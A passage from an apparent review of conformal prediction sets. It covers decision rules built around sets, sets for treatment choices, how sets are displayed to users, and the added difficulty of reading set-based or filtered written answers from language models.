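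### Sets designed around the decision

In the most developed reply, Kiyani and colleagues specified in 2025 what a set is for. They showed that a cautious user who knows only the coverage guarantee does best by finding each action's worst outcome among the labels in the set, then taking the action whose worst outcome is least bad. In the example above, the worst cost of home treatment is 100 and the worst cost of referral is 5, so the doctor refers both patients. This protects against a missed melanoma but has a higher average cost for the patient with a 3% risk. Hullman and colleagues accept that such caution may suit medicine. For users who follow this rule, well-designed sets lead to decisions no worse than those made by choosing the actions directly.

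Zheng and Jin (2026), in *Prediction Sets for Counterfactual Decisions*, extend the idea to decisions that affect the outcome, such as a choice between treatments. Their method builds one set of likely outcomes for each treatment. The rule tends to select treatments whose sets look good, and a set may look good only because it omits the bad outcome that will occur, so a separate 90% guarantee for each set is not enough. If there are two treatments and their sets fail for different patients, the chosen set could fail for up to 20% of patients. Zheng and Jin therefore require the guarantee to hold for the treatment that the rule selects. In simulations and on data from an email-marketing experiment, their method achieved higher utility than existing approaches. These results apply when the rule is followed, and people given the sets might not follow it.

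Other work changes what people see. *Should I stay or should I show?* (2026) studies when to show a set and when to withhold it, using the responses that Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez collected. *Hierarchical Conformal Classification* (2025) allows broad categories in a set, so that "dog" could replace a long list of breeds. The raters, who were the paper's own authors, preferred its sets in 52% of judgements on one dataset and 58% on another. They found very broad labels such as "object" unhelpful. Methods that make a written answer vaguer until it is likely enough to be correct could have the same problem.

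### From labels to written answers

People in these experiments chose among short labels. Sets of written answers take much longer to read. Five labels take a few seconds, but five 300-word answers take about six minutes at 240 words a minute. The reader also has to work out where the answers disagree, and the only difference may be one date in the third paragraph. Even with labels, conformal sets didn't reliably save time.

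Written answers are also harder to check. In the image experiments, people could compare each label with the photograph. Someone who asks who wrote the preface to *Frankenstein* usually has nothing to compare the answers with, and so is closer to the simulated guesser than to the expert. Unlike labels, written answers can include reasons and sources, which might help a reader choose or might make a wrong answer more persuasive.

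Set size is also a less reliable signal with generated text than with labels, because answers can be repeated or wrongly merged, as described earlier.

Claim filters differ most from the tested displays because readers can't see what was removed. People shown a conformal set of emotions still saw all ten options and could choose one outside the set. If a filter deletes a warning about a drug interaction from a medical answer, every remaining sentence may be true, but the reader has no sign that anything is missing. A short answer could mean that the question was simple or that the filter deleted most of the text. Marking the gaps would show where the system was unsure, but readers might then ask to see the deleted claims and believe them. A trial could compare how often people make the right decision when the same answers are unfiltered, filtered, or filtered with the gaps marked.
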